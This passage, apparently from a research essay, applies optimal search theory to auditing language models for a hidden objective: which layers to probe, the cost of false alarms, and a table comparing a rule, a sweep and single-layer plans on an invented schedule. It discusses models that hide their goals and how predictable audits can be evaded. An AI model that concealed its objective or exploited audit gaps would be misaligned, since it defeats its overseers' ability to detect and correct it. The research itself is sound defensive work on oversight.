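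NanoZK's ranking is useful only if the provider doesn't know which layers the auditor will check, or if the auditor accepts that some changes will go undetected. A model that hides its objective would create a similar problem. *A Classical Search Game in Discrete Locations* (Clarkson, Lin and Glazebrook, 2021) treats this problem as a game in which the searcher should choose at random among a few fixed search orders, with no more orders than cells. False alarms require a smaller change. *Optimal discrete search with imperfect specificity* (Kress, Lin and Szechtman, 2008) proves that the rule still holds if the searcher adds the expected cost of checking false alarms to the cost of each look.

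Most auditors who read activations use one standard layer. Sheshadri and colleagues tested nine strengths for their steering tools but always applied them at layer 40. Others first test every layer on planted targets. Torrielli and colleagues used 100 samples per layer and could read the planted word over a run of consecutive layers in every model. In Qwen3.6-27B, reading halfway through the model named the word in 6% of tests, while reading three quarters of the way through named it in 41%. The best of the three depths that the oracles were trained on was always within five percentage points of the best layer.

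We can use the invented schedule to compare these habits with the rule. The sweep below checks layer 20, layer 40 and the heads in turn, then repeats. The last column is the average cost for an auditor who stops after 13 units or on finding the objective.

| Plan | Found after 4 units | Found after 9 units | Found after 13 units | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 0.320 | 0.470 | 0.654 | 8.62 |
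| Sweep | 0.105 | 0.494 | 0.633 | 9.23 |
| Layer 20 only | 0.266 | 0.336 | 0.347 | 9.61 |
| Layer 40 only | 0.000 | 0.291 | 0.299 | 10.90 |

Searching only one layer is by far the worst plan, because it can never find an objective in the other cells. The sweep takes only 7% more units than the rule on average, and is briefly ahead after 9 units because it does the set-up earlier. The numbers for a real network are so uncertain that an auditor could easily lose more than 7% by entering the wrong detection probabilities into the rule.

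A sweep is sensible with simple probes, but an auditor who trains an activation reader for every layer in turn may run out of budget before reaching the right one. The order matters most for these expensive looks, and their costs are also the easiest of the rule's three numbers to estimate. He and colleagues showed that cost forecasts can be accurate for another expensive step, testing a claim about how a network works. They recorded the expected number of experiments for each claim in advance, and 89% of their audits stayed within the predicted range.
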